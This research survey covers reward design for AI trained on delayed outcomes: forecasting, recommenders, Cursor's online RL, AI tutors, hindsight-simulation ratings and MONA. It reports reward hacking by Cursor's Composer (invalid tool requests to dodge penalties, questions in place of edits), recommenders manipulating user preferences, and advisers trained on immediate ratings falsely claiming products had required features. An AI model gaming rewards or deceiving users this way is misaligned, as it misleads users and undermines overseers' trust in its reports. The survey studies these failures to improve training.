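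More recent systems also train the model to search for evidence. Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, on 1,028 Polymarket events. On several dates before each event, the model searched a news archive, read articles, ran calculations and gave a forecast. It could see nothing published after the forecast date, and every training event took place after the model's release, so it could not have memorized the results.

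On 230 later events, the share for which the model's top choice was correct rose from 41.6% to 50.5%, and the Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626. These Brier scores add up the errors over all possible outcomes, so they are not comparable with Turtel's. The trained model did about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger general model, but worse than the market. The trained model typically gave the true outcome about two thirds of the probability that the crowd gave it.

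To find the source of the improvement, Ye and colleagues saved the articles the model collected before and after training and gave both sets to the same readers. The newer articles lowered the readers' Brier scores by only 0.011 to 0.016. Given the same articles, the trained model beat the original by about 0.06, so most of the gain came from getting better at turning evidence into probabilities. They also retrained the same base model with the method from *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*. Its Brier score on these events worsened to 0.765, perhaps because it searched less than the untrained model, but its score on a second benchmark improved.

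Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained a smaller model that searches for information on more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions. They report that calibration improved by 30 to 40%, and that the model beat Claude Opus 4.5 on 265 questions, scoring 0.254 against 0.256, at about 5% of the cost. That gap is very small for that number of questions. If their score works like Turtel's, always answering 50% would have scored 0.250, so neither model's forecasts were much use on these questions.

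Leaks remain a concern for all training on past events. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, warn that resolved questions may appear in the text a model first learned from. They also warn that rewarding a single result can teach a model to rationalize it. If an event with a 10% chance happens, the forecast that argued for it most confidently gets the highest reward. Such luck should average out over many questions, but a small training set may not contain enough of them.

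### When people act on the forecasts

When a model is trained on past events, every question is in effect an erasure, because nobody could have read the model's forecast before the outcome. The model therefore has the same limitation as the counterfactual oracle. It predicts what happens when nobody has read its forecasts. This makes no difference for the highest temperature in London, one of Turtel's test questions. But a speaker who sees a forecast of how often he will say "Ukraine" can decide to prove it right or wrong.

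*FutureWorld* trains on a live stream of questions that are still open. The results don't exist yet, so they can't leak, but people could act on a forecast before the event.

If people do act, what the model learns depends on which forecasts the training program compares. If developers publish the model's forecasts of 0.6 and 0.8 for two different banks like the first one, and score each against what happens to its own bank, the expected losses are 0.244 and 0.196. The forecast of 0.8 has the lower loss, so repeated training pushes the model towards 1.

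Now suppose the model produces both forecasts, 0.6 and 0.8, for the same bank, and developers publish one at random and score both against the one result. The expected losses are 0.228 for 0.6 and 0.244 for 0.8, so training moves the model towards the honest forecast of 0.5. The published forecast still changes how uncertain the bank's fate is, but this affects both scores equally, so it cancels out when the program subtracts the group's average. *Future-as-Label* and *AlphaBet* both compare forecasts in such groups. Turtel and colleagues got their best Brier score with a method that instead subtracts a learned estimate of the reward, which may not cancel the shared effect.

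The optimization horizon also matters. In *AlphaBet*, the model forecasts the same event on several dates, and each forecast gets credit only for its own score. Ye and colleagues suggest that future versions could credit earlier steps with later scores, so that the model learns to keep better notes. This would be harmless for past events, which the forecasts can't affect. But if the model were forecasting whether a bank would fail, and depositors read its forecasts, this method would also reward an early forecast that started a run, because every later forecast would then be easy.

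Developers could avoid all of this by withholding a random share of forecasts and training only on those. For the bank with a 20% chance of failing when nobody publishes a forecast, the model would then keep publishing 0.2, and 26% of such banks would still fail.

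## Systems rewarded by what their users do later

Developers can score a forecast when the event resolves even if nobody has read it, but they can score a recommendation by clicks only if users see it. An answer can likewise affect purchases, return visits, accepted code and learning gains only through its reader. Since no design can avoid this dependence on the reader, developers have to decide which changes in her should count toward the reward.

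The delay varies widely. A click comes within seconds, a return visit after a day or a month, and an exam grade at the end of a school term. The longer developers wait to measure the outcome, the more reward an answer can get by changing what the reader likes, believes or can do.

### One user over two days

Suppose a news app can show a user either item X or item Y today, and the same item again tomorrow. She clicks X with probability 0.6 on both days. She clicks Y with probability 0.5 today, but seeing it shifts her tastes, so tomorrow she clicks it with probability 0.9.

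| Reward | Item X | Item Y |
|---|---|---|
| Today's clicks | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Clicks on both days | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 |
| Both days, with tomorrow scored by her original tastes | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |

A system rewarded for one day of clicks chooses X, and one rewarded for two days chooses Y. If tomorrow's clicks count γ times as much as today's, the system chooses Y whenever γ is above one third. If tomorrow is scored by the user's original tastes, the system chooses X again.

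Cutting the horizon to one day also selects X, but then the reward doesn't depend on anything that happens tomorrow, including whether today's recommendations were good enough to bring her back. The third rule still counts tomorrow's clicks and removes only the extra 0.4 that comes from changing her tastes. These figures don't measure whether the change was bad for her. The clicks would look the same whether Y introduced her to jazz or made her furious about politics.

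### Rewarding the original user's clicks

The third rule is Everitt and colleagues' remedy from *Agent Incentives*. It rewards a recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original preferences. Training still favours posts she would like, since those raise the predicted clicks.

The remedy depends on the preference model's training data. The model has to predict what the user would have clicked before the recommender influenced her, but a running app's logs include people whose tastes it has already changed. Suppose this is true of a share *s* of the people who saw Y in the logs. The model then gives Y a probability of 0.5 + 0.4*s* for tomorrow, which makes Y's two-day total 1.0 + 0.4*s*. Once *s* passes one half, Y again scores higher than X. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the app offered it on its own,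 which keeps the effect of earlier posts out of the prediction.

A frozen model also goes out of date. If the user takes up gardening for her own reasons, the app is still rewarded for showing her posts that suited her last year.

### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turned this remedy into a general method. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate influence. A person's political beliefs are an example, since few designers would want to write down which beliefs a recommender should produce. An asset's price can also be delicate, because deliberately moving it may be illegal.

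Let *Z* be the delicate variable and *U* the total reward. Ordinary training scores an action *a* by

*U*(*a*, *Z*(*a*)),

where *Z*(*a*) is the value *Z* takes after the action. A path-specific objective scores it by

*U*(*a*, *Z*(*ā*)),

where *ā* is some default action. Every other effect of *a* counts in full, but *Z* behaves as if the agent had done *ā*. In the causal diagram, this removes every path from the action to *Z*, so the agent has no control incentive over *Z*.

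The designers have to supply *Z*(*ā*), and Farquhar and colleagues describe three ways to do it. The crudest is to hold *Z* at its present value, as the frozen preference model does. Another is to write a rule for how *Z* tends to change, for example that people come to like their favourite topic slightly more each day. The most principled is to simulate what would have happened to *Z* under a default policy that the designers trust. Whichever method they use, the value must not depend on the action they are scoring, or the incentive comes back.

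The paper illustrates the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short one. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. If the designers treat the person's position as delicate and score each plan as if the person stayed put, pushing gains nothing and the agent walks the long way round. If the person has already fallen in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. It responds to changes in *Z* but has no reason to cause them. (It has no reason to fish the person out, either.)

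### What the designers must model

To apply this to real users, designers need a causal diagram that correctly separates tastes from everything else. They also have to measure tastes at least partly, which is hard because tastes are inside a person's head. And they must decide which changes are off limits, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision. In the recommender, the researchers treated a user's interests as delicate but not her loyalty to the service, because they thought it fine to win loyalty with good recommendations.

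Experiments on users can't supply all of this. An app can show Y to one group and X to another, but it can't give a user who saw Y the tastes she would have had without it. Farquhar and colleagues note that, for effects over more than one step, experiments alone can't identify the quantity the method needs. A designer has to compute it in a simulation or add assumptions.

Even a perfect model removes only the reward for changing tastes. Suppose the user would click Y with probability 0.65 today instead of 0.5. Y now wins under all three rules in the table, with 1.3 against 1.2 under the last one, and her tastes still shift. Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a condition they call stability, which means that unintended side effects are unlikely to be bad. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since people already live with influences pulling in many directions. But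 they also describe a user who would be radicalized by the posts that interest her most. A recommender would show her those posts even if it had no incentive to radicalize her.

### Early experiments on simulated users

Three experiments from 2020 to 2022 tested these ideas on simulated users, with small recommender programs that chose topics or items. The experiments came before developers began training chat assistants on user behaviour at scale.

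Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, asked whether a short horizon stops a system from changing its users. They built a test in which an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Defecting raises its current reward by 0.5 but lowers its next reward by 1. An agent that always defects averages −0.5 per round, and one that always cooperates averages 0. Under myopic training (γ = 0), the agent should learn to defect. Defecting is the desired behaviour in this test because cooperating means giving up reward now to change the situation the agent will face later.

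Plain myopic training almost always passed. The result changed when the researchers added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often learned to cooperate, even though each learner's own training was still myopic, and even when selection used only one round's reward. Krueger and colleagues suggest that an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated last time, so it is receiving the benefit when it is scored. Selection can then spread cooperators based on their current reward alone.

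Q-learning, another standard method, failed even without a population. With the discount factor γ set to zero, three of five runs settled into cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time, apparently because the method did not separate the effect of the current action from that of the previous one. Setting γ to zero therefore does not guarantee myopic behaviour. A company could have the same problem if it trained each version of a recommender on today's clicks and then kept whichever version had the most engaged users.

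The researchers also built a simulated news service in which users became more interested in the topics they saw, and used the service more if they liked its recommendations. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. To counter this, the researchers tried moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner would benefit from any change it made. This reduced cooperation in the first test to nearly the level of plain training, but it did not work well in the news service.

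Farquhar and colleagues reused the news service to test path-specific objectives. They changed only the scores that decided which recommenders to copy, computing them as if users' interests had followed a default course. All three ways of setting the default slowed the drift in interests with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. The simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their interests. Accurate recommendations changed them faster because they repeated the same topics.

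Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) compared recommenders that maximized immediate engagement with ones that maximized it over a long horizon in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They scored each recommender's choices by users' tastes at the time, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations. They then trained penalized versions whose reward gave the three scores equal weight.

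| Training | Tastes at the time | Initial tastes | Tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by driving users towards tastes that made their choices more predictable. Its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by users' original tastes. The myopic recommender moved users in the same direction, but less. With the penalty, however, the long-horizon recommender did better than the myopic one on both other measures, because it could plan ahead to keep users near the tastes the designers considered safe.

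These scores used the simulated users' true tastes, which no company can observe. Carroll and colleagues therefore also trained a model to infer tastes from recorded choices and predict how a new recommender would change those tastes. The model ranked the unpenalized and penalized long-horizon recommenders correctly but overestimated the unpenalized one's score by users' initial tastes, at 1.28 when the true score was −0.08. It also requires an assumption about how tastes determine choices.

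The researchers deliberately built an environment that rewarded manipulation, so the results don't show how often manipulation is rewarded in reality. They noted in 2022 that nobody had measured how much real recommenders shift preferences in undesirable ways, although YouTube, Meta and others were already using reinforcement learning to make recommendations.

### Assistants trained on programmers' behaviour

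More recent systems learn from the behaviour of real users. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has described two of them. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how the company trains the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. The programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

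0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

so the model gains by making a suggestion only when *p* is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether it leads to further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

The model handles more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and the share that users accepted was 28% higher. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives about 1.01, so if people used the editor as much as before, they accepted about as many suggestions and dismissed fewer.

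Pressing Tab is closer to reading-time approval than to a later outcome, since the programmer usually decides before she has run the code. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a similar system for Continue, an open-source coding tool. Its reward counts a suggestion as accepted if the user presses Tab within 10 seconds, and as rejected if she doesn't or makes other edits instead.

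Cursor waits longer when it trains Composer, an agent that reads files, edits code and runs commands. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that users typically respond within an hour of a suggested edit. Cursor turns those responses into rewards, updates the model, checks it on a set of standard tests and releases it, all in about five hours. In a trial that gave different users different versions, the updated model's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, its users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and it responded 10.3% faster.

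Composer also learned two reward hacks during training. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid request to one of its tools. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks where it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward. For example, if success earns 1, failure earns −1, and Composer has a 30% chance of success, an honest attempt has an expected reward of −0.4. An invalid request avoids that penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures.

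The other hack was harder to recognize because it resembled good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so Composer could avoid a penalty for risky code by asking the user a question instead of writing code. Some of these questions are useful, but the reward never gave Composer a reason to stop asking, and it made fewer and fewer edits. Cursor noticed the decline in its monitoring data and changed the reward.

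Jackson and colleagues argue that training on real use makes hacking a bigger risk but also harder to get away with, because people who are trying to finish their work complain when the model cheats, whereas in a simulation a cheating model just gets a higher score. The argument works for failures that users or staff can see. But neither hack depended on deceiving the programmer, and a hack that did might not cause complaints. An edit with a hidden security flaw can stay in the code as long as a sound one, and a programmer who trusts a persuasive explanation won't send a dissatisfied message.

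Cursor expects future agents to work for hours before the user looks at the result. Feedback will then come less often, but users will judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit. This should reveal some flaws that nobody would spot within an hour.

### Tutors trained on students' results

A tutor is meant to change the user. Suppose a student can solve a type of problem with probability 0.4 before a lesson and 0.8 after it. Scoring the lesson by her original knowledge would give 0.4 however good the lesson was, so applying the remedy for recommenders to tutors would remove the reward for teaching. Designers of tutors need a measure that rises only if the student has learned something.

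Her success during practice is not such a measure, because the tutor can raise it by giving away the answers. Bailey (2026), in *AI Works in Education When It Makes Learning Harder, Not Easier*, describes a randomized trial with 1,000 high school students in Turkey. Those using GPT-4 did much better on practice problems, but scored 17% worse once they no longer had it. The chatbot would have done well under a reward based on practice but badly under one based on the later test.

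Researchers have begun to train tutors on measures closer to learning, though so far mostly with simulated students. *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) collected several possible tutor replies at each point in a conversation. One model predicted whether each reply would lead the student to answer correctly on her next turn, and another judged whether the reply followed good teaching practice. A small language model then learned to prefer the replies that did well on both. Its replies made a correct next answer more likely, and its teaching was comparable in quality to that of the much larger GPT-4o. But the reward covers only one turn and relies on a prediction of how the student will answer.

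*From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025) describes a tutor that learns from whole conversations with a simulated student. The main reward depends on whether the student can solve the problem after the conversation. Revealing the solution would also raise that reward, so the researchers added a second one for good teaching. The two rewards conflict. According to *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), pushing harder for immediate success made the tutor reveal more solutions, while stricter teaching standards lowered the share of problems solved. The researchers who trained the tutor acknowledge that real learning would show up in a delayed test on new problems, and that they used only one simulated student and no real ones in training.

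Adak and colleagues surveyed 88 studies of AI tutors. Only 15 trained the tutor's way of teaching, and 34 measured some later result for the learner or the task. They describe a trade-off between rewards for each reply, which are easy to learn from but easy to exploit, and delayed results, which reflect learning more closely but are noisy. A tutor trained with a simulated student can also learn to exploit the simulation and earn reward without teaching anyone.

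Researchers have mainly used real students' results to test AI tutors after training. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a British trial of LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching, with 165 students. Students whose human tutors supervised LearnLM did at least as well as those who chatted with human tutors alone. The supervisors could revise every message before sending it, so the trial doesn't show how well the model would do by itself.

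A larger trial in Taipei tested an algorithm that chooses each student's next practice problem. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Adak and colleagues describe a Python course for 1,047 students at ten high schools. All of them had the same material and chatbot, but half got problems in an order that the algorithm adapted to each student. According to The Hechinger Report, the algorithm used each student's answers, how often they revised their code and the quality of their conversations with the chatbot. The researchers report that students with the adaptive order did better on an in-person exam, taken without devices after about five months.

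An exam like this is much harder to game than a practice score, but it would provide very little training data. The whole course produced about a thousand exam results, each reflecting months of problems and conversations, with nothing to show which had helped.

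## Ratings given after seeing simulated consequences

Liang and colleagues have a language model simulate what happens after a user acts on an answer, and the rater sees the simulated result before scoring the answer. This avoids waiting months for a real result such as an exam grade. They call the method Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), and published the final version in 2026 in the Findings of the ACL, a conference on language processing.

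### Foresight value and hindsight value

Let *z* be the user's state of mind after the conversation, including what she now believes. Let *s* be the state of the world, such as whether a TV has the feature she needs, and let U(*s*, *z*) be the total discounted benefit she can expect from then on. If *b*(*s*) is the probability that she now gives to *s*, then

foresight value = Σ *b*(*s*) U(*s*, *z*),

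where the sum covers every possible state. Reading-time approval can reflect only this value. For the hindsight value, the probabilities come from a world model, a program that predicts what will happen:

hindsight value = Σ P(*s*) U(*s*, *z*).

The user's state of mind appears in both formulas because it determines what she does. It also sets the probabilities, but only in the first formula.

Suppose a shop's cheapest TV has a 30% chance of meeting a customer's requirement. If she buys it, she gains 1 if it meets the requirement and loses 1 if it doesn't. If she leaves without buying, she gets 0. She leaves if a frank adviser tells her the odds, but buys if a boastful one convinces her that the chance is 80%.

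| Answer | Decision | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | Leaves | 0 | 0 |
| Boastful | Buys | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 |

Designers can keep P(*s*) independent of the conversation by leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt. Liang and colleagues argue that the adviser then has no incentive to distort the prediction, even if the adviser's own model makes it badly. If the world model estimated the chance at 40%, the boast would score −0.2 and still lose.

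But an adviser can be rewarded because of a world model error that it did not cause. If the world model's estimate of the chance were 60%, the boast would score 0.2 and training would favour it. The boast does not change this estimate, but it gets the customer to buy something that the world model overrates. Training would favour any other answer that did the same.

In a 2024 workshop version of the paper, Liang and colleagues credited the benefit to "simply delaying human feedback". The later explanation is more precise, because a delay helps only if the rater learns something in the meantime. For example, a customer who leaves the TV in its box for a month will give the adviser the same rating as she did on the first day.

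How far ahead the rater needs to see depends on the discount γ. Liang and colleagues prove that if she sees *N* steps, the steps she misses can change the difference in value between two courses of events by at most

γ^(*N*+1) × R / (1 − γ),

where R is the gap between the highest and lowest possible reward for one step. With γ at 0.9 and R at 1, the limit is 9 for *N* = 0, which is how they classify ordinary RLHF. It falls to 3.1 for ten steps and 0.05 for fifty. The proof covers only the cost of stopping early, so errors in the simulated steps come on top.

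### From advice to rating

The training data come from simulated shopping trips:

1. The adviser, which is the model in training, talks to a simulated customer who has one firm requirement.
2. The customer picks option A, B or C, or buys nothing.
3. The world model supplies the result, for example whether the TV she bought has the 8K resolution she needed.
4. The rater compares two such trips, knowing both the conversations and the results, and picks the shop with the better service.

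In the comparison runs, the rater chooses without seeing the results. Liang and colleagues call these runs RLHF, although a language model gave the ratings there too. In the main experiments, Llama-3.1-70B acted as the customer, the rater and the world model. The advisers were two much smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B.

The researchers built three settings, which were an online marketplace, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. Each has ten categories, such as laptops or Italian restaurants. The adviser has a table of each option's price and eight features, with some features unspecified. The customer can see at most the prices, so she has to ask about the features. For each setting, the researchers collected 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation, and tested the advisers on 1,200 further scenarios.

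They trained advisers with two standard methods, PPO and DPO. PPO uses a reward model fitted to the comparisons, while DPO trains the adviser directly on the comparisons.

They also varied how much the rater learns. Under partial hindsight, she gets limited information, such as whether the chosen item meets the requirement. Under oracle hindsight, she gets all the information, including facts about the options the customer passed over. This would matter in the case of the saver whose adviser told her to take out a loan and put the money in her account. A rater who saw only the simulated balance would favour that advice, but probably not if she also saw the loan.

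### What a purchase is worth

To check the ratings, Liang and colleagues calculated a utility for each decision. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying an item that fails the requirement scores −1. A suitable item scores

cheapest suitable price ÷ price paid.

In one test, the customer needed a TV with 8K resolution. Options A ($1,860) and C ($1,438) had it, and the resolution of option B ($1,010) was unspecified. The adviser trained on immediate ratings said that B had 8K, and the customer bought B. The adviser trained with partial hindsight recommended C.

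If B lacks 8K, buying C scores 1, buying A scores 1,438 ÷ 1,860 = 0.77, and buying B scores −1. If B has 8K, it is the cheapest suitable TV, so buying B scores 1 and buying C scores only 1,010 ÷ 1,438 = 0.70. B is therefore the better choice only if the chance that it has 8K is above about 87%. The measure penalizes hopeful guesses heavily, but the penalty doesn't depend on how much money the customer wastes, since every unsuitable item scores −1.

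### High ratings for bad purchases

Under immediate ratings, satisfaction rose throughout training while utility fell. These are the final marketplace results for Llama-2-7B, with ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1:

| Training | Average rating | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings, PPO | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Immediate ratings, DPO | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Partial hindsight, PPO | 0.41 | 0.18 |
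| Partial hindsight, DPO | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Partial hindsight, PPO, with the adviser's own model as world model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Only unsuitable purchases score below zero, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something that failed their one requirement. They would have done better to buy nothing, yet they gave almost perfect ratings. The hindsight-trained advisers left customers only slightly better off than if they had bought nothing. In the last row, a weaker world model that made more mistakes still gave a positive utility, which supports the argument about independence.

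The researchers report that oracle hindsight aligned ratings with utility. When they trained Llama-3-8B in the restaurant and course settings, using immediate ratings again raised satisfaction but lowered utility, while using hindsight ratings raised utility.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, explains how the bad purchases came about by examining what the advisers trained on immediate ratings told customers about the feature they had asked for. When the table did not specify whether the cheapest item had that feature, Llama-3-8B claimed that it did in 20.9% of cases before training and 84.5% after. When the table listed the feature as absent, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. Answers to separate multiple-choice questions suggested that the model still had the correct product information but had mostly stopped reporting it. The follow-up reuses the same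 group's models and scenarios, so it is not an independent replication.

### Two hundred shoppers

To test whether the result held for people, Liang and colleagues recruited 200 participants online. Each was given one of ten shopping scenarios and a Llama-3-8B adviser trained either on immediate ratings or with partial hindsight. Participants could ask about the required feature or the price and read replies the adviser had written in advance. They then bought an item or left, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Next, buyers learned whether the item met the requirement. Everyone then rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item. These choices were used to calculate the regret rate.

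| | Trained on immediate ratings (RLHF) | Trained with partial hindsight (RLHS) |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two advisers received nearly the same immediate ratings. Among people who used the RLHF adviser, those ratings did not correlate significantly with utility. Once participants knew the result, the RLHF adviser's rating fell by more than a point, while the RLHS adviser's stayed the same. This is the best evidence for RLHS, because the people rating the advisers had no part in training them.

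The study is still a narrow test. Participants who didn't buy anything received no further information, so if the adviser had wrongly told a participant that no item was suitable, she had no reason to lower her rating. The purchases were imaginary and a typical session took five minutes, so "hindsight" meant reading one more message on a screen. All the advice came from ten scenarios, so the study sampled people better than it sampled answers.

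People may also revise their opinions less when they learn something other than that their choice plainly failed. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 people chose a book with an AI system's help, and the researchers then told them about the commercial influence under study, but nothing about whether the book was any good. The share who kept their book fell by only 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the version of the assistant.

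Training used no human ratings, so the method also depends on how well Llama-3.1-70B imitates customers. Liang and colleagues checked this on ten training scenarios, with 30 people per scenario. The model's preferred shop matched the majority's choice every time, and its decisions matched people's 95% of the time. Ten matches out of ten is encouraging, but a model that agreed with the majority in only three out of four scenarios would still match all ten about once in 18 attempts.

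### Truthfulness outside the shop

The researchers also gave the marketplace-trained models standard tests unrelated to shopping. HaluEval tests whether a model can tell if a given text contains made-up information. TrustLLM covers several kinds of trustworthiness, including whether a model refuses to disclose people's email addresses.

| Test | Llama-3-8B | After RLHF | After RLHS |
|---|---|---|---|
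| HaluEval, question answering | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| HaluEval, summaries | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| TrustLLM, avoiding made-up information | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| TrustLLM, refusing to disclose addresses | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| TrustLLM, answers that shift with the user's preference (lower is better) | 0.685 | 0.700 | 0.667 |

The RLHS model also beat the RLHF model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out false answers. But on HaluEval, most of the gap arises because RLHF made the original model worse. The RLHF model's question-answering score fell to chance, while RLHS left the original model almost unchanged. On TrustLLM, the gains are clearer for made-up information and privacy than for sycophancy, where the difference is under two points. The paper gives no margins of error for these scores.

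### What the rater still doesn't see

Liang and colleagues describe one failure caused by partial hindsight. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks and could not see the prices. Options A and B both had adjustable racks and cost $950 and $770. The table did not specify the racks of option C, which cost $584. The adviser trained with partial hindsight said that only A was suitable. The customer bought it and got her adjustable racks, so the rater saw nothing wrong with the outcome. However, she had paid $180 more than B would have cost, and her utility was 0.81. The researchers warn that partial hindsight may still encourage an adviser to conceal prices or lie about them.

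Even under oracle hindsight, the adviser earns reward through the decision it causes, so it has a control incentive, in the sense used earlier, over what the customer does. Designers usually want this, but an adviser could also persuade a customer that she never needed 8K, so that she buys a cheaper TV and is pleased with it when she sees the outcome. Neither the formulas nor the experiments could show this effect, because the formulas assume her preferences are fixed and the customer's instructions in the experiments fixed her requirement. The rater also still reads the conversation, so a charming adviser may score higher than a blunt one with the same result.

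The independence argument holds most easily when the user has few options. In the marketplace, the adviser could affect the simulation only through the user's choice among four options. If the saver followed a ten-page plan written by her adviser, the world model would need the plan as input to predict its outcome, and training could favour plans for which the model predicts better outcomes than they would produce.

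*Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) describes training of this second kind. An agent writes a solution to a research task, and a language model reads the solution and predicts the score it would get if someone ran it. The solution doesn't have to be run, but the prediction is no longer independent of the text being judged. The paper notes that predicted and real results can differ and proposes a way to reduce the gap.

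Each shopping trip also ends with one decision and one fact about it. Liang and colleagues say that longer chains of cause and effect would need simulations that adapt to the situation, and that users with different tolerances for risk may need different simulations.

### Simulating the rest of the conversation

Other methods simulate what the user will say next instead of what will happen to her afterwards. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang (2024) observed that raters usually judge a reply only by what came before it. This makes a clarifying question look worse than a direct answer, because its benefit comes a turn later. Simulating the later turns before choosing the preferred reply improved F1, a combined measure of how correct and how complete the answers were, by 5%. *CollabLLM* (2025) extends the idea to longer collaborations by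 rewarding each reply according to the simulated conversations that could follow it. Both methods make replies more useful within the conversation, but neither would expose an adviser whose customer finds out about the TV only when she gets home.

*World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains a recommender on simulated user reactions. A model of user behaviour, frozen before this training, predicts how a particular person would respond to items they never saw, and those predictions serve as rewards. The same model also simulated the user in a ten-turn test, so the paper acknowledges that the test measures the recommender's agreement with the simulator, not real long-term satisfaction. There was no trial with live users, whereas Liang and colleagues used real people as shoppers, though their purchases were not real.

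### Real consequences

An easier way to account for later consequences is to ask raters to think about them. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), people ranked six replies to someone seeking advice, first by what the person would most want to receive now and then by what was most likely to help in the longer run. The second ranking may well be wiser, but it is still a foresight value, and the paper labels it a judgment rather than an observed outcome.

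*ReLiveGym* (2026) uses real outcomes. It runs agents through recorded weeks of events. After each simulated day, it adds a summary to the agent's memory, covering the agent's commitments, how they turned out and how many false alarms the agent raised. In another version, three agents run side by side, and only commitments from the agent with the best record so far are accepted. Neither version retrains the model, so the feedback affects later decisions but isn't used as a training reward.

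Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, explain why real long-term outcomes rarely reach training. Diary studies and surveys that follow people over months are slow and hard to scale up. When someone's life changes, it is hard to tell which of a model's habits contributed, because so much else was going on. The findings also tend to arrive after developers have finished the model. But some harms develop over time, and a simulation that stops after one decision would miss them. Denton and colleagues cite a year-long study of cancer specialists who at first became more productive with AI and then gradually lost expertise. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models optimized for well-being, describes a user who spent days absorbed in a story that a chatbot kept encouraging, while his sleep and eating deteriorated.

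Denton and colleagues add that someone has to decide what counts as a good result. In the marketplace, the customer states one requirement and a formula determines how good the result is. But people disagree about what a good life is, and a developer who rewards answers for improving users' lives may overrule what the users say they want.

Real hindsight ratings would also lose the protection of independence, because over a real year the advice can change both the saver's account and what she counts as a success. Farquhar and colleagues do not let approval in MONA depend on observed outcomes for a related reason. If it did, an early step could earn reward through a result it had helped bring about.

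## MONA's experiments with approval kept apart from outcomes

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Each step gets credit only for its own reward, but part of that reward is a rater's estimate of how useful the step will be later. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented the method in 2025 at ICML, a machine learning conference.

Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing it and changing the reward, which fails if nobody notices. The researchers expect future systems to find strategies that people can't follow well enough to judge. They therefore tried to remove the incentive to learn such strategies, so that safety would not depend on detecting them.

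### The two objectives

Ordinary training and MONA give the action at step *i* credit for different things:

| Training | Credit for the action at step *i* |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | *r*ᵢ + γ*r*ᵢ₊₁ + γ²*r*ᵢ₊₂ + … |
| MONA | *r*ᵢ + *A*ᵢ |

Here *r*ᵢ is the immediate reward and *A*ᵢ is the approval, the rater's estimate of how much the action has improved the agent's prospects. A step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response it could react to, so in a chat each reply is usually one step.

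Farquhar and colleagues allow many sources of approval, including people's scores, a hand-written formula and another language model. The agent may explain why its action is a good idea before the rater decides, although this gives it another way to mislead her. But the approval must not depend on observing what the action led to.

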